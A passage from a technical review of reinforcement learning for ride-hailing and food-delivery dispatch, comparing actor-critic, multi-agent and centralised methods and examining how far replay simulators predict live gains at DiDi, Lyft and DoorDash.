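Actor-critic methods are attractive mainly because they can coordinate cars. An actor can use the positions of other cars as input, unlike a value function that depends only on place and time. Because the actor outputs probabilities, it can also send a third of the idle cars to one district and leave the rest where they are, whereas a rule that always picks the highest value would send them all.

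In pooling, the worth of a match depends on who is already in the car, how far out of their way the new rider would take them, and who else might order along the route. A fare plus the value of a destination can't easily capture all of this. A solver that works only on the current batch also can't hold a car for a future rider unless engineers build that into the weights, whereas an actor can choose to wait as one of its actions.

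None of this strictly requires an actor. BMG-Q accounts for neighbouring vehicles in its Q-values, other researchers have estimated values for pooled rides, and DiDi's Brazilian team delays orders with a separate module. An actor helps most when there are so many possible actions that finding the one with the highest Q-value at every update is hard.

### Moving empty cars zone by zone

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied actor-critic learning to repositioning in *Efficient Large-Scale Fleet Management via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each idle car is formally an agent, but the method treats cars in the same zone at the same time as interchangeable, so in practice it learns one policy per zone. The state contains the number of cars and orders in every zone, the time, and the car's location. Every ten minutes, a car can stay or move to one of the six neighbouring hexagonal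 zones.

The reward is the average income of the cars that end up in the same zone. This average falls when too many cars go to one zone, so the actor gets a higher reward for spreading them out. All the agents share one critic, which receives information about the whole city during training.

The researchers also use masks, which set the probability of certain moves to zero before each car's move is chosen. One mask blocks moves off the map or into a lake. Another blocks moves to zones with a lower critic value than the car's current zone, which stops neighbouring zones from pointlessly swapping cars. If an actor gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and a mask removes the first, the other two become 60% and 40%.

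In a simulator built from DiDi's records in Chengdu, the method raised total fares by about 15% compared with no repositioning, and raised the share of orders served from about 82% to about 95%. A Q-learning version with the same masks did almost exactly as well, so the gain seems to come mostly from the citywide information, the shared reward and the masks, and very little from the actor. The simulated drivers also go where the policy sends them, which human drivers don't have to do.

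### Replacing the neighbours with an average

A critic could estimate the value of a driver's choice more accurately if its inputs included what every other driver was doing, but with 1,000 drivers that would add 999 actions. *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) uses an approximation from physics that replaces the separate actions of a driver's neighbours with one average. This average roughly measures how many drivers are heading for the same neighbourhood relative to the orders available.

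Here, each driver is an agent, and the task is to match drivers with orders. The state describes the driver's surroundings, including nearby drivers and orders, and the action is choosing one of the available orders. The reward combines the fare with a measure of the car shortage at the destination. During training, the critic receives the average behaviour of neighbouring drivers. If ten drivers all take trips to the same suburb, it can learn that the tenth trip is worth less than its fare suggests. After training, the actor needs only local information.

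In simulations, some of them based on DiDi data, drivers earned more and answered more orders with this method than with the alternatives in the study, and the gap between demand and supply at rush hour narrowed. However, an average can hide how cars are distributed, since ten cars spread evenly over a neighbourhood can produce the same number as ten queuing outside one station.

### Assigning one car after another

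*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ride-Hailing* (Feng, Gluzman and Dai, 2020) keeps a single central decision-maker but has it handle the cars one at a time. If 1,000 cars have five options each, the number of possible joint decisions has 699 digits. Handling the cars one at a time replaces that single decision with 1,000 choices among five options.

The state contains the time, where the cars are or soon will be, and which riders are waiting. For each car in turn, the policy can assign a rider with a particular destination, send the car elsewhere without a rider, or leave it alone. The program updates the state before moving to the next car. If the first four cars have taken the riders at the airport, the state for the fifth car no longer includes those riders.

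The team trained the policy with PPO, using the number of requests served as the reward, and tested it in simulation on a small network of regions built from DiDi data. The experiment showed that a standard actor-critic method can handle a whole fleet this way, because adding cars lengthens the sequence of decisions without increasing the number of actions to choose from at each step. However, the regions are coarse, and the policy doesn't distinguish between two cars in the same region. A real dispatcher has to, because one car may be able to reach the rider much sooner than the other.

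### One network for the whole fleet

*Triple-BERT* (Zhao and Li, 2025) examines whether dispatch needs separate learners. Its state lists every open order and every car, with each car's location, riders on board, free seats and the time when it can next take an order. The network is based on the structure of BERT, a language model in which the representation of each word depends on all the other words in a text. In *Triple-BERT*, cars and orders take the place of words.

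An action is a complete assignment of cars to orders. To avoid listing every possible assignment, the actor gives each car a probability for every order and for taking none. An assignment's score is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Suppose car A has a probability of 0.6 for order 1 and 0.35 for order 2, and car B has 0.7 and 0.2. Giving order 1 to A and order 2 to B scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reverse scores 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, so A gets order 2 even though its probability for order 1 is higher. The final step still uses a solver. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, a standard solver can find the best assignment by treating the log-probabilities as match weights.

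The reward gives points for each assigned order and for the fare. It subtracts the driver's pay, the number of riders who will now arrive late and the extra travel time for everyone on board. Zhao and Li first train the network with Q-learning, as if every driver were a separate agent. They then switch to a single central actor with two critics, and use the lower of the critics' estimates to curb overestimation. For simplicity, they do not subtract an expected value from the actor's update.

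Zhao and Li simulated pooled rides using recorded Manhattan taxi orders. The simulation had 1,000 cars with three seats each, and riders gave up after five minutes without a match. They trained the system on one half-hour, from 7:00 to 7:30 pm on 17 July 2024, and tested it on other half-hours of the same day. The table shows results for it and three of the five methods they compared it with.

| Method | Reward score | Orders served | Average pickup (minutes) | Average detour (minutes) |
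|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPool (independent Q-learning) | 12,724 | 91% | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| BMG-Q (Q-learning with neighbours) | 13,036 | 92% | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| CEVD (blends neighbours' Q-values) | 13,158 | 94% | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Triple-BERT | 14,730 | 98% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Triple-BERT without the first stage | 10,665 | 87% | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Zhao and Li report that Triple-BERT earned an 11.95% higher reward than CEVD, the best of the rival methods, served 4.26% more orders and had 22.25% shorter pickups. The reward is a score whose weights they chose, so the 11.95% isn't a gain in income. They acknowledge that three of the rivals, including CEVD, originally used rewards that mostly counted orders, and that the more complicated reward may have put those three at a disadvantage.

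The size of the gain depends on the market. In an artificially busy half-hour with 6,775 orders and 1,500 cars, Triple-BERT scored 19% above the best competing method, but with 2,000 cars the margin was 8%. In Queens, where trips are more spread out, it was 4%. This makes sense because better assignment matters less when there are enough cars for everyone or when all the cars are far away.

All of these results come from simulation, and this simulation makes some optimistic assumptions. Cars travel at a default speed of 60 km/h, far above what Manhattan traffic usually allows, and drivers cannot refuse orders. Each run lasts 30 minutes, too short to show whether the policy leaves cars in the wrong places for the rest of the evening.

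### Learning when to match

A much smaller actor can just decide when to run the solver. In Bao and colleagues' design, a single agent chooses at each step whether to match everyone now or let riders and drivers accumulate. Its state has six numbers: the time, the time since the last match, the number of unmatched riders, their average and longest waits, and the number of free drivers.

The reward is a penalty for waiting. Each unmatched rider adds to it at every step. When the agent triggers a match, the penalty also includes the matched riders' pickup times and, in pooling, their detour delays. This makes learning hard because the penalty for long pickups appears only when the agent matches riders. If it waits, it gets no signal about whether the available matches are improving.

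Bao and colleagues address this with potential-based reward shaping. At every step, the program calculates what the total pickup time would be if it matched now, and the agent earns a bonus when that total falls. If the total would be 60 minutes now and 50 minutes one step later, waiting earns an immediate bonus of 10. A correction at the last step cancels the sum of these bonuses, so each policy's total reward stays the same, and so does the best policy, but the agent gets useful feedback much sooner.

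The agent was trained with PPO in a simulator based on Manhattan trip records from early 2022. The simulator fixes car speeds at 40 km/h and lets at most two orders share a car. The agent reduced waiting and detour delays compared with matching at fixed intervals. However, its state contains no map, and each decision about when to match applies to the whole market, although the best moment to match in a crowded centre may be a bad one in the suburbs. DiDi's module in Brazil, by contrast, can delay one driver-order pair and let another go ahead.

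### GenMatch: a live test without the solver

GenMatch, which DiDi developed for its markets outside China, is the only system here that removes the solver. DiDi trains it by supervised learning, with past trips as examples of good matches, so it isn't an actor-critic method or any other kind of reinforcement learning.

The network takes a whole batch as input, including which drivers compete for which orders. It estimates the chances of acceptance and cancellation for each pair and combines them with pickup time, revenue and other business signals, including an estimate of future value. It then picks the most promising pair, removes every other pair with the same driver or order, rescores the rest, and repeats until no pairs are left. Like Feng's method, it builds the assignment step by step, so each choice can affect the next.

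To train the network, Liu and colleagues take the pairs in each recorded batch that led to completed trips and shuffle them, since their sequence has no business meaning. The network learns to select these pairs over the other candidates. The training data don't include what would have happened with the pairs that DiDi didn't try, and no reward measures how an assignment affects the market an hour later.

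Greedy solvers did worse than exact ones in DiDi's own simulations, but GenMatch makes up for picking greedily by scoring repeatedly. When the researchers froze its first set of scores and gave them to an exact solver, completion rates in the simulator fell by 1.2% to 3.1%.

DiDi tested GenMatch on live traffic in three cities for 14 days, alternating between the new and old systems in one-hour blocks. The five cities mentioned in the paper include two where the team only replayed recorded orders. In the three live cities, the completion rate rose by 3.86%, the total value of completed trips rose by 2.97%, and pickups became 1.84% shorter. These are the company's own figures, and the cities are small by DiDi's standards, with about 1,700 to 13,800 completed orders a day.

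In the same paper's replays, several reinforcement learning methods completed fewer orders than the company's existing pipeline: V1D3, DiDi's 2022 dispatcher and two multi-agent methods, CoRide and CoopRide. CoRide did worst, with completion rates 1.0% to 2.5% lower than the pipeline's. The multi-agent methods were built for long-term coordination across a city, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a comparison that focuses on the current batch may not capture the benefits of that coordination. Rankings of dispatch methods also change between tests, including in a common benchmark.

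### DoorDash gives each store a small choice

In food delivery, a multi-agent method runs in a live market. InfoQ's *DoorDash Scales Dispatch 10x While Maintaining 99.99% Peak Availability* (2026) describes how the American delivery company replaced a single large optimisation engine with a distributed system that has ten times the throughput and supports multi-agent reinforcement learning.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a system in which each store is an agent, but all stores share one policy and no store chooses a courier. Every 20 seconds, the policy uses a store's outstanding deliveries, how long couriers are waiting there and how scarce they are to adjust the optimiser's weight on fast delivery. It multiplies the weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A lower weight makes the optimiser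 more likely to give one courier several orders. The optimiser still assigns orders to couriers, subject to its usual constraints.

The reward falls as deliveries take longer and as couriers spend more time than a direct trip would need. DoorDash averages the reward over a region because one store's choice affects the couriers available to its neighbours. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging makes it harder to tell which store's decision helped.

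The team used Q-learning and didn't need an actor because there were only five actions. To collect data, it tried random multipliers in 0.5% of its regions, chosen again every two hours, for about two days. For another two days, it mixed random choices with those of a first trained policy. Training also included a penalty on high values for actions with little support in the data.

DoorDash then ran a two-week live test across about 4,000 regions, randomly reassigning each region to the old or new policy every two hours. The share of deliveries that travelled with another order rose by about 0.5 percentage points from 47.5%. Couriers' active time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds out of 1,163, or about 0.1%, and their waiting time at stores fell by 0.9 seconds. Customers' delivery times did not change significantly. The gains per delivery are tiny but can add up at DoorDash's scale. As with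 DiDi, the figures come from the company's own staff.

### Separate learners on a platform that sees everything

Researchers designed multi-agent learning largely for settings where no one can observe the whole system, such as groups of robots that each see only their own surroundings. A ride-hailing platform already knows where its cars and orders are. Splitting the problem among separate learners discards some of that information, which researchers then have to restore through neighbours' averages or shared critics.

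Independent learners also treat the rest of the fleet as part of their environment, so the environment keeps changing as the others learn. An action that earned a high reward earlier can fail later because every other car has learned it too. Giving all the agents one shared reward encourages cooperation but makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, and some may learn to do very little. A critic that takes the whole fleet as input becomes harder to train as the fleet grows. In Triple-BERT's tests, two methods of this kind, HIVES and CEVD, did well early in training and then became unstable.

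The best argument for separate learners is the amount of data they produce. One step with 1,000 cars gives 1,000 records if each car is a learner, but only one if the whole fleet is a single learner. Zhao and Li ran into this problem when they trained their central network without the multi-agent first stage. It did not converge and scored below all five rivals. On the question in their subtitle, whether dispatch really needs multi-agent learning, they conclude that the central method plans better but still needs multi-agent training to get started.

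Another of their experiments further weakens the case for centralisation. They gave the competing methods Triple-BERT's improved way of processing information about each car and order. In the half-hour used for training, this raised the score of DeepPool, the simplest independent method, from 13,332 to 14,570, within about 6% of the full Triple-BERT's 15,388. Much of the original gap therefore came from better inputs to the network rather than from central decisions.

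With a central network, a fault in one data feed can also affect the whole city, because the network's choice for each car depends on data about all the others. Speed seems less of an obstacle, at least at moderate scale. Triple-BERT took under 0.2 seconds to make a decision with 2,000 cars and 500 orders.

Much of this dispute is about training, since dispatch stays central in either case. Even methods described as independent rely on a central step to make sure that two cars don't get the same order. Treating each driver's day as a separate source of experience is a sensible way to get more data, and DiDi's model of one typical driver does much the same. There is little reason to go further and let the drivers' policies diverge.

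### Why the solver stays

Most ride-hailing deployments that companies have documented, including DiDi's and Lyft's, learn values and leave the assignment to a solver, probably mainly because of the data available. The policy-gradient step requires data on the results of the current actor's own choices, while a company's records show the results of the existing dispatcher's choices. Researchers can correct for the difference, but the correction becomes unreliable when the two policies disagree often. Companies can learn a value function for the existing dispatcher directly from those records.

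The alternative is to let the actor experiment, either in a simulator or on real riders. DoorDash could let its agents choose at random because they pick among five mild adjustments and the optimiser keeps the results reasonable. But an actor that picked drivers at random might send a rider in the city centre a car from the airport.

A solver also keeps every assignment valid even when the learned values are wrong, and engineers can adjust it without retraining a network. Wu and colleagues give similar reasons for keeping DoorDash's optimiser. They say the narrow interface preserves its safeguards and keeps the service fast and reliable.

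GenMatch shows that a company can do without the solver, but its predictions also improve dispatch when the solver is kept. In the same live test, DiDi tried a version that kept the old formula and the exact solver and used only GenMatch's predictions of acceptance and cancellation. That version raised the completion rate by 1.93%, half of the full system's gain, but shortened pickups by 4.85%, compared with 1.84% for the full system.

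## How far can a built simulator be trusted?

Most of the evidence for multi-agent and actor-critic dispatchers comes from simulators, which let researchers try a policy thousands of times without making a real rider wait. The usual type is a replay simulator, which feeds recorded orders to simulated drivers under a new policy. The orders are real, but almost everything that happens after the dispatcher makes a match is an assumption or a prediction.

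### How a replay simulator works

*ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of DiDi's simulators in detail. The company built it to test a system in which a language model writes profiles of groups of riders and drivers, and DiDi's prediction model uses the profiles as extra inputs. The simulator replays five days of orders in each of three Brazilian cities.

1. Place the drivers where GPS records show they were, and use past records to decide how long each one stays online.
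2. Release each order at its recorded time, with its real origin, destination and price, including any surge.
3. Every two seconds, list the driver-order pairs within 1,500 metres of each other and get pickup times from DiDi's routing service.
4. Score the pairs with the dispatcher under test and solve the matching.
5. For each match, draw three random outcomes from predicted probabilities: whether the driver accepts, whether the driver then cancels, and whether the rider does.
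6. Put failed orders back in the queue for up to 180 seconds, and free each successful driver at the destination.
7. Add up the trips, fares and waiting times, then run the same days with another dispatcher and compare the totals.

The simulator needs predictions in step 5 because the new dispatcher pairs riders with different drivers, and the records don't show how those drivers would have responded. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with Lyft's match scores. Lyft's logs contain scores only for riders and drivers who were free at the same time. If a new policy keeps a driver idle until a later rider appears, the logs have no score for that pair. The team replaced the real scores with a simple formula, 1 / (1 + distance), where distance is the straight line between driver and rider.

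### What stays fixed

A simulator also needs a rule for everything it doesn't model, and the simplest is to assume that nothing changes. Simulators differ in what they hold fixed, but these five choices are common.

| Held fixed | What could happen in a real market | Likely error in the new policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Riders order more often after short waits and less often after long ones | Too low if the policy improves service, too high if it neglects some riders |
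| Travel times | Traffic slows cars in busy districts | Too high if the policy sends many cars to the same place |
| Driver acceptance | Drivers refuse long pickups and poor trips | Too high if the policy makes more of these offers |
| Prices | Surge pricing eases when better dispatch relieves a shortage | Income too high, number of trips possibly too low |
| Hours worked | Drivers stay online longer when they earn more | Number of trips too low, income per driver too high |

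Suppose a recorded fare of \$20 includes a surge multiplier of 1.5. If better dispatch would have lowered the multiplier to 1.2, the fare would have been \$16, but the replay still credits the new policy with \$20. The lower price would also have attracted riders who gave up when they saw the original quote, and the order log doesn't include them. The first error overstates the new policy's revenue and the second understates it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

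A simulator that gives every driver the same acceptance rate can also make a good policy look worse than it is, because it can't reward the policy for telling drivers apart. In one of DiDi's Brazilian cities, Lyu and colleagues found that drivers at the 90th percentile accepted offers about eight times as often as those at the 10th. In 16% of dispatch rounds, some drivers accepted an order that others refused.

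Small assumptions about riders' patience also affect a simulator's results. Ekbatani and colleagues simulated 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in an American city to test offering each Lyft ride to up to three drivers at once. Riders found a driver in about 39 seconds on average, compared with 43 when Lyft asked one driver at a time. In the simulation, each unmatched rider has a 1% chance of giving up every three seconds. At that rate, about 87.8% of riders are still waiting after 39 seconds and 86.6% after 43, so the faster match keeps roughly 1.2 more riders in every hundred. With a 2% chance of giving up, it would keep about 2.0 more.

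The Lyft simulation also assumes that nobody cancels after a match and that drivers keep accepting offers as they did before. Under the new system, a driver can accept a ride and lose it to another driver. Drivers who lose rides this way repeatedly may stop responding, which would make the real gain smaller than the simulated one. Ekbatani and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in drivers' behaviour for later work.

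### Training and testing under the same rules

A simulator's errors do more harm when a policy is trained in it as well as tested in it. A simple rule such as "send the nearest car" doesn't adapt to a false assumption, but a learning algorithm will exploit one if that raises its score. If simulated drivers never refuse, the algorithm may learn to send them 15 minutes across town for lucrative trips. Every test in the same simulator will then show this working, although real drivers would decline the offers.

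Testing on new dates shows whether the policy has merely memorised the training orders, but it doesn't solve this problem because the simulated drivers are just as obedient on those dates.

Choosing the best of many settings creates a similar bias, even without a learning algorithm. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a dispatcher, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the top score will be about 1.9 points too high. To get a fair estimate, the team has to retest that version on days that weren't part of the first test.

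DiDi's early value functions were less exposed to this danger because Qin and colleagues learned them from real trips and used the simulator only for evaluation. The team behind the 2022 dispatcher tuned its match weights in the simulator, so the simulated results may somewhat overstate the dispatcher's performance, especially in the two cities for which the team reports tuned coefficients.

### RideGym: a different ranking from the same methods

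Academic teams usually build their own simulators, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from the method or from the simulator. *RideGym*, published in July 2026, offers a shared simulator and uses it to compare simple dispatchers with five learned ones on pooled rides in Manhattan.

The simulated fleet has 1,000 four-seat cars, which drive at a constant 35 km/h on real streets without congestion. The orders come from New York's public trip records, which give only the zones where each trip starts and ends. The developers placed each start and end point at random within 500 metres of the centre of its zone, so the pickup distances are partly invented. They also drew the number of passengers at random from one to four, which makes a party of four as common as a person travelling alone. Riders leave if they haven't been matched with a car after three minutes.

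The learned methods trained on data from 6 to 12 April 2026. The reported results cover two hours of one test day, 14 April. The quiet hour, from 10 am, had 6,863 orders, and the busy hour, from 6 pm, had 11,219. Each result is an average of three runs. The spread between runs indicates how much chance affects the result, but not how the methods would perform on other days or in other cities.

In the busy hour, a greedy dispatcher that sends each order in turn to the nearest available car served 78.4% of orders. The learned methods' results depended heavily on the exploration noise used in training.

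| Method | Served, forced-pair noise | Served, scaled noise | Completed, forced-pair noise | Completed, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDA | 75.0% | 79.0% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| BMG-Q | 76.2% | 78.7% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| MF-DDQN | 71.6% | 80.2% | 58.9% | 66.2% |
| CV-Net | 75.1% | 79.4% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Assignment-Net | 73.7% | 87.2% | 64.8% | 77.3% |
| Greedy (no training) | 78.4% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 65.1% |

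All five learned methods served fewer orders than the greedy dispatcher under forced-pair noise, but matched or beat it under scaled noise. Assignment-Net gained 13.5 points and rose from fourth to first among the learned methods. Its gain was nearly three times the gap between the best and worst learned methods under forced-pair noise.

A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value never finds out whether another action would have been better, so training has to include some random choices. In a video game, the program can press a random button. In dispatch, if each car chose at random, several might pick the same order, so researchers usually change the Q-values of the driver-order pairs randomly and then let the solver match drivers to orders as usual.

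Forced-pair noise gives each pair a small chance of receiving an infinite Q-value, so the solver chooses that pair if it can. Suppose there are 1,000 cars and 100 open orders, and any car can take any order. Even at an exploration rate of 1%, about 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs receive an infinite value, or ten for each order. Almost every order then goes to a random car, so the training data contains very few sensible assignments until the rate is almost zero. A limit on pickup distance would weaken this effect. The developers also say that many forced pairs conflict and the solver has to discard most of them, which makes exploration both insufficient and biased.

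Scaled noise adds a random number to every Q-value, with a typical size that depends on how much the Q-values vary. If the Q-values have a standard deviation of 2 and the exploration rate is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A pair worth 9 then overtakes a pair worth 10 about 24% of the time, while a pair worth 4 almost never does. The learner therefore tries close alternatives much more often than terrible ones.

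The exploration rate falls to zero by the end of training, so the change in ranking must come from what the networks were trained on before then. With forced-pair noise, Assignment-Net, which processes each car's planned stops in sequence, may have learned to avoid most sharing because the random combinations in its training were so poor. Its riders' average detour in the busy hour was only 0.2 minutes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 minutes for the other learned methods. With scaled noise, its average detour rose to 0.5 minutes and it served far more people.

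The ranking also depends on the measure. With forced-pair noise, Assignment-Net came fourth in orders served but first in orders completed within the hour. With scaled noise, REDA and BMG-Q served slightly more orders than the greedy dispatcher but completed slightly fewer. All five learned methods had shorter average waits than the greedy dispatcher with both kinds of noise. The learned methods could turn down orders, and their training reward subtracted points for delays and detours, so they weren't trained to maximise exactly the share of orders served.

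In *RideGym*, greedy dispatch served 78.4% of orders in the busy hour, while the exact solver, Kuhn–Munkres, served only 74.1%. In DiDi's replays, the exact solver completed more orders than greedy dispatch. *RideGym* simulates pooling, matches only once a minute and has its exact solver minimise only distance. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

The benchmark has limits as a way to compare methods. Its CV-Net uses the multi-resolution map from DiDi's CVNet but omits the smoothness penalty and trains the network differently, so its score doesn't show how well DiDi's system would perform. Two of the benchmark's developers also designed Assignment-Net, and their team introduced the scaled noise that put it in first place. They acknowledge that many methods are sensitive to their settings and that one group can't tune them all. Still, the effect of scaled noise casts doubt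 on earlier rankings, because many papers don't specify how they added noise.

### DiDi's 2022 dispatcher, simulated and live

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report both simulated and live results for the same system, which is rare. In DiDi's simulator, their dispatcher raised total driver income by 4.3%, 1.4% and 4.2% in three cities. In live tests, the average gain was 1.3%. The simulator appears to overstate the gain by about two or three times, although the two sets of results have only two cities in common, which the paper calls City I and City II.

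| City and measure | Simulated gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| City I, driver income | 4.28% | 1.98% |
| City I, orders answered | 7.08% | 0.09% |
| City I, orders completed | 3.57% | 0.26% |
| City II, driver income | 1.36% | 1.26% |
| City II, orders answered | 3.46% | 0.53% |
| City II, orders completed | 1.64% | 0.68% |

The simulator's estimate of the income gain was close to the live gain in City II but more than twice the live gain in City I. Its service estimates were much worse. It predicted a larger increase in completed orders in City I, but the larger increase occurred in City II, so a manager who used the simulator to decide where to launch first would have chosen the wrong city on that measure.

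The live results also varied widely between cities, which the average doesn't show. It weights each city by its number of requests, and Cities I and II account for 86% of them. Driver income rose by 0.28% in City IV and 0.15% in City VI, and fell by 0.74% in City V. A simple average over the five cities is only about 0.6%. The team suggests that the old method already works well in smaller cities because supply and demand are so sparse there. It reports no simulated results for the three smaller cities, so readers can't tell whether the simulator would have predicted the loss in City V.

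The gaps in the table reflect more than simulator error, because the simulated and live comparisons differed in several ways. The simulations covered three days and used a dispatcher that minimises pickup distance as the baseline. The live tests lasted two weeks, alternated between policies every three hours and used DiDi's standard dispatcher as the baseline. The version of the new system that DiDi tested live was also limited, with special rules for cases such as new drivers and very old orders. DiDi couldn't deploy one part at scale, a filter that removes matches with a low chance of completion and adjusts its threshold every minute, because the live platform couldn't easily supply the feedback it needed. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues argue that these constraints may have reduced the live gains. They give no margins of error for the live results, so some of the smaller differences could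 be due to chance.

### Why the later 5.3% is a different measurement

DiDi fully launched the system in one large city outside China in late December 2021. The team later estimated that the launch improved performance there by about 5.3%. The estimate is close to the best simulated income gains but doesn't confirm them.

The 5.3% refers to an undisclosed mixture of performance measures, which DiDi anonymised for business reasons, and not to driver income alone. It also covers one city, where DiDi had decided to launch after successful tests, whereas the live average covers five.

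Once the new dispatcher ran all day, there was no old dispatcher in the same city to compare it with, so the team used a different method, synthetic difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the launch city with the change in a weighted group of other cities. The weights make the group's past trend resemble that of the launch city. If performance rose by 8% in the launch city and 3% in the comparison group, for example, the estimated effect would be about 5 percentage points. In DiDi's analysis, the group came from 36 nearby cities that still used the old approach.

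This method can capture benefits that build up over days, which a test with three-hour blocks can miss. But it also attributes to the dispatcher the effects of anything else that changed only in the launch city, such as a local holiday, a promotion or a competitor's problems. This is a serious concern because the launch came just before New Year. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues mention seasonal changes as a possible reason for the higher figure and say it was too early for a firm conclusion.

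### What simulators do well

A replay simulator can run two dispatchers on exactly the same orders, which is impossible in a real city. A live comparison between a rainy Tuesday and a dry Wednesday would mix the effect of the weather with that of the dispatcher, but a replay can run both dispatchers on the same Tuesday. This is why Qin and colleagues use simulation to compare versions of a method and choose their settings. They say that capturing the basic interactions between orders, drivers and the dispatcher matters more than reproducing the market in fine detail, which they never meant to do.

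Tuning can produce sensible results even when the predicted gains are too large. In the 2022 system, the automated search gave the fare a weight of 0.43 in City I at the start of the day and 0.008 at the end, with the rest going to the learned values. This fits the system's design, since it starts each day with no estimate of each place's value and learns as orders arrive. In City II, where riders cancelled more often, the search chose a much heavier penalty on long pickups.

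Simulators can also reveal gross errors before drivers lose money. The drop of over 15% in income per vehicle when the repositioning program controlled 2,000 cars happened in a simulator. In the Lyft study, choosing the best set of offers for each batch often gave worse results over the full 25 minutes than a slightly less exact method. A plausible reason, based on the simulation, is that offering a ride to several good drivers at once makes all of them unavailable to other riders while they decide. Engineers can act on such a warning without trusting the exact size of the effect.

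In the 2022 comparison, all three measures improved in both cities, in simulation and live, so the simulator got the direction of every effect right. DiDi's team concludes that the simulator is fairly realistic. However, the three measures tend to rise together, so the six matches are closer to two independent checks, one per city, than to six.

GenMatch provides a better check of rankings because Liu and colleagues tested two versions of it against the same baseline, both in simulation and live in the same city. One version replaces the whole dispatch pipeline, and the other supplies only the predictions.

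| Measure | Predictions only, simulated | Full system, simulated | Predictions only, live | Full system, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders answered | +0.46% | +0.83% | +0.88% | +3.18% |
| Completion rate | +0.67% | +1.17% | +2.31% | +5.37% |
| Value of completed trips | +0.24% | +0.55% | +2.35% | +4.89% |
| Average pickup time | −0.58% | −0.23% | −7.08% | −2.20% |

The simulator ranked the two versions correctly on every measure, including that the full system would complete more trips and that the predictions alone would shorten pickups more. But it greatly understated most of the gains. The cause is unclear, but the simulator replays the recorded list of possible driver-order pairs as well as the orders themselves, which may limit how much a better policy can change the market.

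This evidence covers one city and two closely related versions of a system, so it doesn't prove that simulators can rank very different methods. In City II, DiDi's 2022 simulator ranked the new dispatcher last among three learned methods for driver income, behind V1D3 and CVNet. The live tests included only the new dispatcher, so that ranking is unconfirmed.

### Do calibrated and learned simulators come closer?

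Calibration means adjusting a simulator until it reproduces a figure from the real market. *CoRide* (2019) randomly samples real orders from the same time of day, brings cars online and offline according to past patterns, and checks drivers' total income against the real total. *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar simulator, which earlier researchers had checked against the total value of trips. *A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (2023) sets the number and locations of cars from Hong Kong taxi records, then compares the share of time that cars are occupied in the simulator with the real share, and reports a good fit.

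A good fit of this kind shows that the simulator can reproduce the market under the old policy, but not what would happen under a new one. Two simulators could both have cars carrying passengers 60% of the time, one because riders are scarce and the other because drivers refuse half their offers. Both would fit the data equally well, but a dispatcher that predicts refusals would help only where drivers refuse. The Hong Kong platform's developers chose their measure partly because it is relatively insensitive to the detailed settings of the market. That makes calibration easier, but it also lets a simulator pass the check with many of those settings wrong.

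Learned simulators replace some of the fixed rules with models trained on past behaviour. In *Balancing Interference and Correlation in Spatial Experimental Designs* (2025), a trained model predicts whether each driver will accept an order, and idle drivers move as they did in the historical data. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone accepts, but the model has learned only from offers that the old dispatcher made. If that dispatcher rarely sent anyone on a 12-minute pickup, the model has little evidence of how drivers respond to one, so the simulated results for a new policy that relies on long pickups will depend on a guess. The paper also treats the average over many simulated days as the true effect of a policy, to check whether different experimental designs can recover it. This is a reasonable way to test the designs, but it can't test the simulator.

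DiDi's profile simulator is the most detailed one here. It uses the company's own matching method and routing service, and it models refusals and cancellations separately. Even so, it predicted that the profile system would raise the value of completed trips by 4.02% in one city, where a 14-day live test found a gain of 0.47%. The completion rate rose by 6.03% in simulation and 0.33% in the live test. Part of the difference may come from the baselines. The simulation compared the system with a dispatcher that minimises pickup distance, while the live test presumably used DiDi's existing dispatcher, which is harder to beat.

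Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a circular design, in which the same model scores the possible matches and then determines their outcomes. Suppose two drivers each have a 60% chance of accepting an order, but the model estimates 70% for one and 50% for the other. A dispatcher that picks the driver with the higher estimate gets a 70% acceptance rate in the simulator, because the simulator uses the same estimates. A dispatcher that ignores the estimates and picks each driver equally often gets 60%. The simulator therefore shows a gain of ten percentage points, although both dispatchers would get 60% with the real drivers.

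They also note that the simulator omits factors such as drivers who work for several apps, sudden changes in demand and other experiments running at the same time. They therefore use it to predict the direction of an effect and to rank methods, but not to estimate the effect's size. Every measure they compared moved in the predicted direction. But their live test compared only one version of the system with the existing one, so it couldn't confirm the simulator's ranking of the other language models they had tried.

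More realistic components haven't reliably narrowed the gap between simulated and live gains. The profile simulator overstated the live gain in the value of completed trips almost ninefold, while the GenMatch simulator understated it almost ninefold. A company can't correct these errors by dividing every simulated gain by the same number. A second outcome model, trained on data that the dispatcher's model hasn't used, would make the test less circular. But if both models learn from offers that the old dispatcher chose, they will still lack data on some of the same kinds of offers.

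## How can a dispatcher be tested on a live market?

Simulated gains can be several times too large or too small, so companies also test new dispatchers on real riders and drivers. Software companies usually run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare the results. This works when one user's version doesn't affect other users, but on a ride-hailing platform it usually does affect them, because riders share the same drivers.

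### Why splitting riders into two groups fails

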